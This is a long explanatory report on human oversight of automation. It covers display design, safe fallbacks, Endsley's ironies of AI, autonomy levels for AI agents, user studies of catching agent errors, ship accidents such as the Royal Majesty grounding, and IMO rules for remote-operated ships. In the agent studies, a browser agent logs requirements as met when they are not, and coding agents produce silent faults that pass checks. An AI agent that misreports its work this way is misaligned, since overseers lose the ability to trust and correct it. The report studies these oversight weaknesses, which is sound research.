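| Automate only where necessary, to keep people engaged | The officer still chooses the turn in ordinary traffic | Experiments, with some contrary results |
| Be consistent | The same button cancels every automatic manoeuvre | Judgement |
| Combine information to improve awareness | One chart shows ships, shoals and the planned turn | Judgement, informed by accidents |
| Fit people's goals and how they think about the task | The display gives the time left to turn | Judgement |
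| Make a change to human control obvious | A sound and a large message announce it | Experiments on the problem, fewer on the cure |
| Be transparent | The display marks each ship the system has detected | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Avoid complexity | The system has three modes instead of twelve | Accidents and studies of confused pilots |

The division is rough, since most of the principles draw on general research on displays, but it matters in practice. For instance, the eye-tracking experiment is evidence that airline pilots miss mode changes, but not that a larger message would help.

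Other rulebooks depend on judgement at least as much. The FAA design standard has similar rules, many taken from the principles of the aviation researcher Charles Billings. One requires automation to leave the user in command because the user is responsible for the outcome and the automation may fail. That is a good argument, but it isn't experimental evidence. Another rule allows automation only if it improves performance without reducing people's involvement or awareness. If Endsley is right that people lose awareness when they stop doing a task, this rule, read strictly, would forbid much useful automation, including most autopilots.

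The principles also conflict. Showing more of the system's reasoning makes the display more complex, and leaving decisions to the officer gives up some of the automation's benefit.

Endsley herself doesn't think good design solves the whole problem. She told Congress that even with better displays and vigilant people, the effects of reduced engagement are "difficult to overcome". This is the best argument for a strategy in which nobody has to take over quickly.

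### Letting the system make itself safe

When something goes wrong, a system with a safe fallback puts itself in a state where it can wait for help. A car pulls over, and a ship in open water slows down or holds its position. This gives the person time to find out what happened. Bainbridge's advice on automatic shutdown was an early version of this strategy.

In practice, level 4 cars differ from level 3 cars mainly in having this kind of fallback. Eriksson, in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, notes that until cars reach level 4, drivers must stay prepared to resume control, even though research shows that automation slows their reactions. Design principles on Patient Safety Learning's website also warn against unrealistic assumptions about people's ability to monitor a system and intervene. An alarm is not enough if a driver needs 27 seconds to take over and the car can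 give only ten.

A fallback first requires a nearby safe state. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its automation has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. A shut-down reactor still needs cooling, and at Three Mile Island the core melted after the reactor had shut down. Stopping is often reasonable for a ship in open water, but in a narrow channel with a strong current, a stopped ship may drift onto the rocks or into the path of the next ship. The safe state can therefore change during a voyage, and the system needs to select the right one before the ship enters a place where stopping is dangerous.

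The system also has to detect when something is wrong. Endsley contrasts MCAS on the 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor, with a version for a US Air Force tanker that compared two sensors and could engage only once. When two sensors disagree, software can at least detect that one is wrong and stop acting on either. This prevents a dangerous action without requiring the pilot to diagnose the fault, but it works only because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

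The fallback has to survive the failure that triggers it. A ship that loses electrical power can't hold its position with electric thrusters, and a car that loses its cameras needs another way to find the side of the road. Backup power, sensors and brakes cost money, and engineers have to show that one fault won't disable both the normal system and its backup.

Proving that a system is safe enough without a person takes a lot of evidence. According to Endsley's slides, American drivers in 2015 had one crash in about 490,000 miles and one fatal crash in about 95 million miles. She argues that cars have to beat that record before they are safer on their own. To be 95% confident that a car has fewer fatal crashes than those drivers, it would have to be driven about 285 million miles without a fatal crash. Companies can make the task easier by limiting where the system operates. Waymo's driverless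 taxis, for example, work in areas the company has mapped, and can stop and contact staff when the software can't determine what to do.

A car that stops in a motorway lane whenever its camera detects something odd puts other drivers at risk, and a ship that stops for every false radar echo will miss its schedule. Operators will then want to override this fallback, and may make a habit of it. The designer has to balance false alarms against the failures that a less cautious system would miss.

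Where a good fallback exists, relying on it for sudden handovers is better than trying to keep a person alert for months. It helps much less with takeovers, because it only handles failures that the system recognizes. The person has to deal with the rest, which come without warning. For example, a ship that hasn't detected a wooden boat ahead won't stop for it. The officer still needs a display of the vessels the system has detected, enough time to compare it with the view outside, and a control that stops the ship.

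## Do the findings apply to systems that learn?

An officer who checks a display of detected vessels against the view outside needs to know which boats the system tends to miss. If programmers wrote the detection rules, somebody can look them up. A rule that discards weak radar echoes, for example, will often remove small wooden boats from the display in rain. Engineers train many newer systems by machine learning instead, in which software adjusts itself to fit many examples, such as photographs labelled "boat" or "no boat". Even the developers may not know which features of a picture such a system relies on.

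The limits of a system that learns are harder to state, and its errors are harder to foresee. If few of the training photographs showed boats against a low sun, the system may miss such boats, and operators will not find this weakness described in any document.

An update can also change the conditions in which a system fails. In an invented example, a system misses 10 of every 100 boats, all of them in rain. Officers have learned to watch closely when it rains, so they spot eight of the 10. A new version misses only five of every 100, all of them against a low sun. Officers don't expect misses in those conditions, so they spot only one of the five. The system now misses half as many boats, but the number missed by both the system and the officers has risen from two to four.

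Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the decision systems now in use run on models that developers have already trained. Such systems don't necessarily change all the time, so an officer would face new behaviour after an update rather than in the middle of a watch. Ordinary software gets updates too, but its programmers can usually list what they changed.

### Endsley's five ironies

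Endsley's *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that Bainbridge's ironies of automation still hold for AI, and adds five more.

**AI is still not that intelligent.** Endsley wrote that AI copes badly with situations unlike its training and lacks a model of cause and effect, so people will have to oversee it. Her description of ChatGPT as able only to rephrase the information in its database and predict the next words is out of date, because AI systems now plan changes to software, write them, test them and correct their own mistakes. But these systems still sometimes fail, which is enough to support her conclusion that people will have to oversee them.

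**People understand AI less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive.** People predict what a machine will do from a mental model, a working idea of how it behaves. They have to build their model of a trained system from experience, and Endsley cites research in which people formed very inaccurate models and were slow to give them up.

**People compensate less well for an AI's shortcomings as the AI becomes more capable.** People who realize they are poorly informed act cautiously and look for more information, but Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how much people knew about a situation and how much they thought they knew. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both reports may be accurate, since a driver who isn't steering can look around more at some moments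 and stop paying attention at others.

**The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limits and biases.** Users rarely know what was in the training data. They also tend to start from the system's answer and look for evidence for or against it, so they don't judge it independently.

**The more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it.** A fluent answer leaves out cues such as a fact's source and how certain it is. In a 2023 test, ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 known misinformation topics. That figure is weak evidence about current systems, but a fluent error is harder to spot than a garbled one.

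The article reviews other research and includes no experiment comparing trained with programmed automation. Endsley says only that "it can be argued" that AI makes the failure to compensate worse. The ironies are therefore plausible predictions, and there is better evidence for the human weaknesses than for learning systems aggravating them.

Endsley wants developers to test each changed version with users before releasing it, and operators to get refresher training. The boat example shows why, though this would be expensive for a supplier that updates its system every month. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she says industrial safety systems need thorough testing, unlike film recommendations, where a bad result does little harm.

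### People and AI as a team

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on AI for military command, reaches similar conclusions. Endsley's article draws on it, so the two are not independent. The committee behind the report expected a team of people and AI to outperform either alone only if people can:

- understand and predict what the AI will do
- trust it to the right degree
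- make accurate decisions with its advice
- control it in time

The committee also warned that AI advice affects people's judgement, so they cannot assess that advice independently. For systems that learn and change, the National Academies recommend displays that show in real time what the AI is doing, and testing throughout the system's life. The report lists 57 research objectives, some more than ten years away.

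A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found, as Wilson and colleagues summarize it, that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it otherwise. One likely reason for the losses is that people who can't tell good advice from bad will overrule some correct answers. But a person who slightly lowers average performance could still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

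### Grading the user's role

AI agents are programs, built around AI models, that carry out tasks by, for example, searching the web, editing files and running code. The user is a supervisor in Sheridan's sense, because they set a goal, watch or go away, and check the result.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role they leave to the user. Its running example is a request for a report on the economic effects of AI.

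| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and researches, and the agent helps on request | Directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work in parallel | Edits the plan or takes over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes, and asks for the user's preferences | Comments, pauses the agent or requests changes |
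| 4 | Approver | The agent does nearly everything, but asks for passwords and for approval of certain actions | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Reads the log or switches the agent off |

Sheridan and Verplank's scale mainly grades who decides on an action, while this scale describes a working relationship over a long task. The approver level therefore combines two of the older levels, since the agent needs consent for some actions and is fully automatic for the rest. The level doesn't specify which actions need approval, and that determines what happens when the user is inattentive. An agent that asks before every payment and one that asks only above $10,000 could both be at level 4.

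Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. This could avoid part of the automation conundrum, since a more capable system doesn't have to take over more decisions. But the user still has to think about each request, and Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep users from approving requests without considering them.

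The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses the scale to help decide how strictly an organization should control its agents. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five levels of its own and relates them to Sheridan and Verplank's. The vocabulary can confuse people, because *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also lists an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues on which a "consultant" is an AI that advises a person, while Feng and colleagues use the word for a person who advises the AI.

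They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's model, its tools or the environment it works in. This rule handles updates sensibly, but the proposed test is less convincing. Evaluators would first run the agent alone, then add help from a user until it succeeds often enough. The test measures how much help the agent needs but doesn't show whether users catch its errors. An agent that often fails and never asks for help might receive a low autonomy level, although in practice it runs unattended.

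### What "human in the loop" means

Companies and regulators often respond to worries about AI by promising a "human in the loop". Wilson and colleagues object that the phrase mixes two meanings. In a control loop, a person receives information from the machine and sends instructions back, as in Sheridan's diagrams of remote control, whereas keeping someone in the loop in an office only means keeping them informed. A user at the observer level gets only a log and an off switch, but a company could still advertise a human in the loop. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

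The label can matter legally, because EU data protection law gives people certain rights over decisions based solely on automated processing, and adding a nominal reviewer may remove those rights. Wilson and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. Their claim that decision systems contain no real loop fits a loan decision better than an agent, which reads the results of its actions and can take new instructions. They suggest asking what the person can see, when the person can intervene and whether intervening has any effect, and these questions apply equally well to a ship.

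### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate a task get less practice at gathering evidence and weighing alternatives, the skills they need to check it. Overseers also have to judge a stream of actions while doing their own work, and after enough approval requests they stop reading them. The 1993 complacency experiment gives some support to the point about overseeing while doing other work.

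The slogan overstates their evidence on agents. Some of it comes from developers who describe reviewing an agent's work as stultifying. In one study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but they weren't overseeing an agent. A direct test would measure how many errors the same people catch before and after months of supervising an agent.

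Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that an ordinary autopilot doesn't pose. Developers may train the next version of an agent on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth, simplified plans, which users will then examine even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

Their remedies include breaks, regular work without AI, and having users record their own view before they see the agent's. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This is promising because, in the 1993 experiment, people whose automation varied in reliability kept catching its failures. But planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

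One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up.

### How many errors do people catch?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a fault that automatic checks revealed, and in the last two it contained a silent fault that passed the checks. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

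They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with usable results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. This agrees with Endsley's point that people are poor judges of their own awareness.

The programmers did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. In one task, for example, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, the programmers produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases. They recognized it in 30 and misread it on the screen in the other five.

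Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Skill at the job evidently helped more than experience delegating it, so the loss of that skill is a serious concern. The programmers fixed 28% of the faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing their results. This is some evidence that they adapted, although they may simply have realized that the tasks contained traps.

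A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call this result suggestive.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 people used it for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

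The participants found the agent's log long and repetitive, so the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Another 12 people then judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They judged 73% correctly with the ordinary log and 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers in each condition, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones.

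People who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271, though with so few participants this could be chance. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6), possibly because it showed a green tick whenever the agent logged that it had met a requirement, even if it hadn't. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in the same way.

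### What carries over from cockpits and control rooms

People who supervise agents usually have more time than pilots. The programmers who fixed a silent fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Those who missed it were free to take another five minutes, which the crew of Air France 447 did not have. The research on slow takeovers therefore matters less for most office and software work, and the research on noticing errors matters more.

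Records are of limited help. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who had the full log still accepted almost half of the wrong answers. A log lists what the agent did, so it may not reveal a source the agent never consulted. Reversibility is a more dependable advantage. A programmer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it, but nobody can reliably recall a payment or a leaked file, so approvals are most useful just before actions that are hard to reverse.

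The amount of output to supervise is a more familiar problem in control rooms than in cockpits. At 10.8 minutes a task, one person can check between five and six tasks an hour. Five agents that each finish a task every ten minutes produce 30 an hour, so the supervisor could check fewer than one in five that carefully. The operators at Milford Haven faced a similar mismatch with their alarms. Software can check some of the work, but an agent's review of its own work isn't an independent judgement.

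Neither experiment tests the automation conundrum, because the errors were far too common. The coding agent's first attempt was wrong in four of six tasks, and half of the browser agent's answers in the final study were wrong. The experiments also had no group that did the work by hand, so the results show that people miss agents' errors but not that delegation was the cause. The older evidence suggests that people would miss a larger share of errors after weeks in which the agent had always been right. But the programmers were doing exercises with nothing at stake, and people may check more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them.

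An officer supervising a trained navigation system would have fewer of the advantages. As with an agent, an update could change the system's weaknesses, but the officer would have only minutes to notice an error and could not undo a collision.

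## What do accidents on crewed ships show about watching automation?

Ships have had autopilots, electronic charts and alarms for decades, so their accidents give direct evidence of how people supervise automation at sea. Officers can miss an error even when they have much longer than a few minutes to notice it, as those on the cruise ship Royal Majesty did for more than 33 hours in June 1995.

### A loose cable on the Royal Majesty

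The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. This account comes from the official US investigation report, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

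The autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. Within an hour of departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading, speed and last known position. These estimates ignored the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The error grew by about half a mile an hour. Over the whole distance, the ship's track was off by less than two degrees, too little for anyone to notice by looking at the open sea.

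The receiver chirped for one second, then showed the letters SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. It could also have set off a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot but marked them as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions or stop sending, so it had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark.

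The autopilot had its own position alarm, which sounded if the autopilot's dead-reckoning position differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions agreed almost exactly. The map on the radar screen showed the ship on its route until it ran aground.

Endsley's three routes to lost awareness (less monitoring, poorer feedback and passive processing) fit most of what followed.

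| When | What happened | What the officers did | Route that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June, about 13:00 | The receiver switched to dead reckoning, and the console display did not change | Nobody noticed the chirps | Poorer feedback |
| Rest of the voyage | SOL and DR stayed on the receiver's screen | They copied positions from that screen every hour and missed the letters | Less monitoring |
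| Rest of the voyage | Loran-C, a separate radio system, was available to check the position | They did not compare the two properly | Less monitoring |
| 10 June, 18:45 | A buoy appeared on radar where the chief officer expected the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He accepted it without seeing it, though it was probably a different buoy about 17 miles to the west | Passive processing |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer took no action | Passive processing |
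| 21:45 and 22:00 | The master asked about the next buoy | The second officer said he had seen it, but he had not | None |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer took no action | Passive processing |

The evidence for poor monitoring is strong. The officers knew what SOL and DR meant, but all said they had not seen the letters. When the satellite signal had failed on earlier voyages, the map had jumped and the position alarm had usually sounded. They seem to have learned to treat a quiet alarm as a sign of good data. The chief officer testified that he had compared the receiver with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions only a mile apart. The ship was probably more than ten miles off its route by then, and the investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

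Passive processing is harder to establish, because an officer navigating by hand can also mistake one buoy for another. But the chief officer said he saw no need to confirm the buoy because the displays showed the ship on its route. The second officer gave a similar reason for his false report, saying that he had checked the GPS and "was on track". His report deprived the master of the only check that did not depend on the GPS receiver.

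The crew had also mistakenly left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbour. They normally set it to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the keel, and that setting might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The second officer had slept for about seven hours and taken a two-hour nap, and he had two lookouts with him, so tiredness and a lone watch do not explain this accident. Poor training is a better rival explanation, because he had learned the system in three weeks on board, mostly by watching others use it in normal conditions, and had probably seen few faults. The NTSB blamed over-reliance on automation, poor training, the equipment's design and the second officer's failure to act.

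### The Solong and the Stena Immaculate

On 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, anchored off the Humber Estuary in England. One of the Solong's crew died. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) announced its initial findings in *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025), and IIMS, a marine surveyors' institute, reproduced them in *MAIB publishes interim report on North Sea collision*.

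The Solong had held almost the same course since about 01:30. Its master took over as sole watchkeeper at 07:00. At 09:47 the ship struck the tanker at about 16 knots. Visibility in the area varied between a quarter of a nautical mile and two miles. At 16 knots, a ship covers two miles in seven and a half minutes and a quarter of a mile in less than a minute, so the master could not rely on seeing an obstacle through the window in time.

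Neither ship had a dedicated lookout. Riviera reports that the tanker's second officer was almost ten hours into a 12-hour anchor watch that had started around midnight. According to The Maritime Executive's *UK reports says neither ship had lookouts despite patchy visibility*, the rules required a lookout on the Solong in fog. Crowley, the tanker's operator, replied that watch requirements differ for ships at anchor.

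These findings show who was on watch, but not what the master was doing for nearly three hours or whether the Solong's alarms were on. He could have been asleep, distracted, or misreading the radar. The collision is good evidence that a lone watchkeeper is a weak safeguard in fog, but much weaker evidence that automation had taken the master out of the loop.

### The NCL Salten and the missing key

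At 05:06 on 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship NCL Salten ran ashore at Byneset, near Trondheim in Norway. It was travelling at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin (Schuler, *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*, 2025). The second officer was alone on watch and admitted that he had fallen asleep. He had not changed course at the entrance to the fjord, according to the Norwegian news agency report carried by CBS News (2025).

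Ships of this size must carry a bridge watch alarm to deal with this. If nobody on the bridge presses a button or shows other signs of activity for a set time, usually between three and twelve minutes, the system flashes a light, then sounds an alarm on the bridge, and finally alerts the master or another officer. The second officer said that no alarm had sounded, and Norwegian inspectors confirmed that the watch alarm had been off (The Maritime Executive, *Norway confirms bridge alarms were turned off before boxship grounded*, 2025).

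The captain had gone off watch five hours before the grounding. He had not switched the alarm on when the ship left port, and he took the key with him at midnight, so nobody else could activate it (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*). He told the court that a problem with the ship's cargo and draught had distracted him and that he forgot the alarm during the handover. In August 2026 the court gave him a 30-day suspended sentence (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*).

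Prosecutors also charged the second officer. In July 2026, he still denied negligence, according to NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026).

The captain's lawyer argued that the ship was moving so fast that it might have grounded even with the alarm on. That is possible, because at 16 knots it would have covered more than three miles in twelve minutes. The outcome depended on the alarm's setting and on when the second officer fell asleep. Still, an alarm is a poor defence against tiredness and distraction if one tired or distracted person can leave it off for the whole crew.

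Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) had already recommended barriers of this kind for smaller ships, after the skipper of the cargo ship Nora Victoria fell asleep and ran aground in 2014. At the time, cargo ships under 150 gross tonnage were not required to have any protection against a skipper falling asleep.

A watch alarm helps much less when the officer is awake but mistaken. In September 2015, the captain of the Norwegian ferry Godfjord believed he had switched on the autopilot and turned to some work orders on the chart table. Nobody was steering, and the lookout had not come up to the bridge. The ferry turned steadily to port for several minutes until it ran aground, according to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident* (2017). This was a failure of mode awareness, and the captain could have answered a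 watch alarm without noticing his mistake. An alarm would not have helped on the Royal Majesty either, where everyone on the bridge was awake.

### Are people poor monitors, or are they tired?

In MAIB's annual report, published in July 2025, chief inspector Andrew Moll called for a radical rethink of the human watchkeeper's role (MAIB, 2025). He wrote that humans "do not make good monitors" and will find other things to do if under-stimulated (reproduced in IIMS, *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*). He added that people can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of trouble.

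The statement agrees with the laboratory research on vigilance, but Moll's examples support it less well. He cited the Solong and the 2023 collision between the cargo ships Verity and Polesie while his branch was still investigating both. Five people died when the Verity sank. Isle of Man Today's *Damning report into fatal collision which led to sinking of Manx-registered vessel* reports that the finished investigation into the Verity collision found that neither crew had applied the collision rules diligently and that both had accepted an unnecessarily close pass. Accepting such a pass is a bad decision, which is a different failure from not watching.

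Fatigue is the main rival explanation. Maritime Journal's *Fatigue, collisions and understaffed crews* covers it as prominently as poor watchkeeping in its account of the same annual report. In June 2025 the trawler Crystal Stream struck an underwater obstruction off Scotland just after midnight. MAIB found that the skipper, who was alone on watch, was very probably fatigued after his schedule that week (summarized in Baird Maritime's *MAIB*). A rested skipper, or a second person to wake him, might have prevented the accident with no change to the equipment.

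The effects of fatigue and automation are hard to separate, though. An autopilot makes it practical for one person to keep a watch, and it holds the ship's course and speed after that person falls asleep. Sitting still in front of a quiet display at five in the morning also makes it harder to stay awake. Accident reports alone can't show how much each factor matters. Researchers would have to compare accident rates on lone and double watches among equally rested officers.

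A second person does not guarantee a proper lookout. On 28 July 2026, the cargo ship Misje Verde ran down a small pleasure boat in a Swedish fjord, killing a mother and her daughter. A pilot was navigating, while the captain spent much of the voyage on paperwork. Each told the court that he had counted on the other for at least part of the lookout, according to NYHETERsto's *Kaptenen och lotsen döms efter dödsolyckan utanför Tjörn* (2026). An excavator on deck blocked some of the view ahead, but the boat had been visible on radar at times during the last 15 minutes before the collision. The court convicted both men in September. They planned to appeal, according to media reports cited in The Maritime Executive's *Swedish Court Finds Captain and Pilot Negligent in Summer Boating Accident*.

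In December 2025, the chief mate of the cruise ship Coral Adventurer was approaching a harbour in Papua New Guinea in the dark when the electronic chart system would not load a route he had modified until it had passed a safety check. While he dealt with this, the ship missed its first turn. He got it back on course but overshot the second turn, lost track of the surroundings and ran onto a reef. These preliminary facts come from The Maritime Executive's *ATSB* (2026), and the Australian investigators have not yet named a cause. If the chart system contributed, it did so by giving the mate too much to do at the wrong moment rather than too little.

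### Automate the watch, or give the officer more to do?

One response to such accidents is to automate the monitoring as well. The manual for the Royal Majesty's autopilot already warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system, and suggested automatic supervision of the navigation as the next stage of development.

Companies now sell parts of that next stage. In MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), Kalevi Tervo of the engineering company ABB argues that an electronic lookout, which detects other vessels with cameras and other sensors, is most useful in good weather on the open sea. The bridge could then be unattended under certain conditions while the crew rests. This would address fatigue directly and limit the automation to the hours when people are most likely to be bored. ABB develops such systems, so it has an interest in the argument. Douglas Owen, a human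 factors consultant who worked on the same research project, points out that a human lookout may also step in when something distracts the officer, and a digital one would have to be very sophisticated to do the same.

The NCL Salten was entering a fjord and the Solong was in patchy fog, so neither was in the conditions Tervo describes. A simpler system might have helped more on the NCL Salten, if it woke the captain as soon as the ship missed a planned turn and nobody could disable it by taking away a key.

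The opposite response is to keep people involved. The NTSB insisted that the human must have primary responsibility for navigation and should not let electronic displays replace landmarks and buoys. In *Book Review* (2026), Aarset draws a similar conclusion from a new collection on autonomous systems. One of the collection's editors, Stig Ole Johnsen, says that removing people from the bridge will not by itself make ships safe, and that designers should start from the work operators actually have to do. This design philosophy is sensible, but the accidents don't show how much safer a ship designed that way would be.

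Giving the officer more to do helps only if the work provides new information. The Royal Majesty's officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required. But they took the coordinates from the faulty receiver, so the plots always agreed with the map. The captains of the Godfjord and the Misje Verde were also busy, with paperwork.

The two responses can also be combined. The NTSB wanted officers to check their position against landmarks and depth soundings, but it also recommended that bridge systems automatically compare independent position receivers and sound an alarm until somebody silences it. A computer can make that comparison every second with no risk of boredom. The officer's own check is still useful in case the receivers share a fault or someone has wired the alarm incorrectly. Even a rough comparison would have exposed the error on the Royal Majesty.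 If the drift was steady, the satellite receiver and Loran-C would have disagreed by about five miles by midnight on the first night, nearly a full day before the ship ran aground.

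## How are autonomous ships supervised, and what do the rules require?

The Royal Majesty's lookouts saw discoloured water ahead, but someone supervising an uncrewed ship from shore would see it only if a camera showed it. That person works in a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship from which people can supervise or steer it. The main international rules for such ships and centres are in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

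### At a desk in Horten

Massterly, a joint venture of the technology company Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping company Wilhelmsen, runs a remote operations centre in Horten, Norway. The centre oversees three electric ships: the container ship Yara Birkeland, and Marit and Therese, which carry groceries across the Oslofjord for the distributor ASKO.

The chief engineer's job was the first to move ashore. It was a natural place to start because engineers on board already spend much of their time monitoring automation. According to Kongsberg Maritime, an engineer in Horten can monitor and control each ship's power system, ballast water and deck machinery. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* (2026) describes the engineer's screens, which show alarms, camera pictures and drawings of the ship's layout.

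Normally the engineer sees a combined view of all three ships. If one needs help, the display changes to a "high attention mode" for that ship. Kongsberg Maritime and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF are developing a similar arrangement for whole bridge crews. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* describes a system that shows the crew only the most critical information about each ship until one has a problem, then alerts them and shows them the full picture.

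This should work well for handovers, where the ship detects the problem. It is less suited to takeovers, because a crew looking at a summary has little chance of noticing a boat that the ship's software has missed. Massterly's developers are also working on "traffic light" displays that need little attention. If a green light means only that the software has found nothing wrong, it could mislead operators as the valve light did at Three Mile Island.

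Kenneth Vestly, the technician who worked the first three-ship shift, told WorkBoat365 that dialogue with the crews on board made the job work. Those crews can report things the screens don't show, and the centre will lose those reports when the ships sail without crews.

### What the screens leave out

An officer on the bridge can feel the ship start to roll more heavily, hear an engine change its note and look in any direction. A supervisor ashore can detect these things only if the ship has sensors for them. In MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, the survey company Ocean Infinity explains that its shore teams have to make decisions from data instead of direct observation, and plan recoveries in advance because nobody can walk to the engine room.

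Sensors can replace some of what an officer would perceive on board. Under the IMO Code, the system that monitors a ship's stability should measure its motions continuously and raise an alert if they exceed set limits. These measurements are more precise than an officer's sense of balance, but they cover only the quantities the designers thought to include. Under the Code, ships should also have one means of detecting a fire and a separate means of confirming it, which is very important when there is nobody to send to look.

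### When the link drops

A ship should keep its full connection to shore after any single failure in the communication system. If capacity falls for another reason, the system should send data in an order of priority the company has set beforehand. If the connection becomes too poor to operate safely, the ship should enter a fallback state, a predefined condition for when it can't stay within its approved limits.

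The IMO Code doesn't prescribe what the ship should do in a fallback state, such as slow down or anchor. The company must show that the fallback doesn't create an intolerable risk, and it may need several fallbacks. The engines and electrical systems must support the fallback without help from shore. If the ship can't reach any fallback state, contingency plans apply.

The ship should alert its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but a broken link may block that message, so the operators should also be able to see the state of the link. They would then know that they had lost contact, though not necessarily what the ship was doing. A ship that kept going at 12 knots would cover a nautical mile in five minutes without contact, and the operators would have to reassess the traffic around it when the link was restored.

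### Who has control?

Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on board and ashore should show which. This is a sensible precaution against mistakes like the one on the ferry Godfjord, whose captain thought the autopilot was steering when nothing was.

People should be able to override the navigation system from any place that can control navigation. The override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it overrides, because a stop button that relies on the navigation computer won't work if that computer fails. How quickly an override from shore takes effect also depends on the communications link.

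### Why one crew for several ships?

Moving a crew ashore saves some money even if each ship keeps its own crew, because a ship without cabins can be smaller and use less energy. But the company still has to pay the crew, and now also has to pay for the centre and the communications. It saves more if ships share crew members. If one engineer covers three ships, for example, each shift needs one engineer instead of three.

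SINTEF also points to a shortage of seafarers. A 2021 industry report predicted that shipping would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026. Shore jobs might attract people who want to live at home, or who can't work on a ship because they use a wheelchair.

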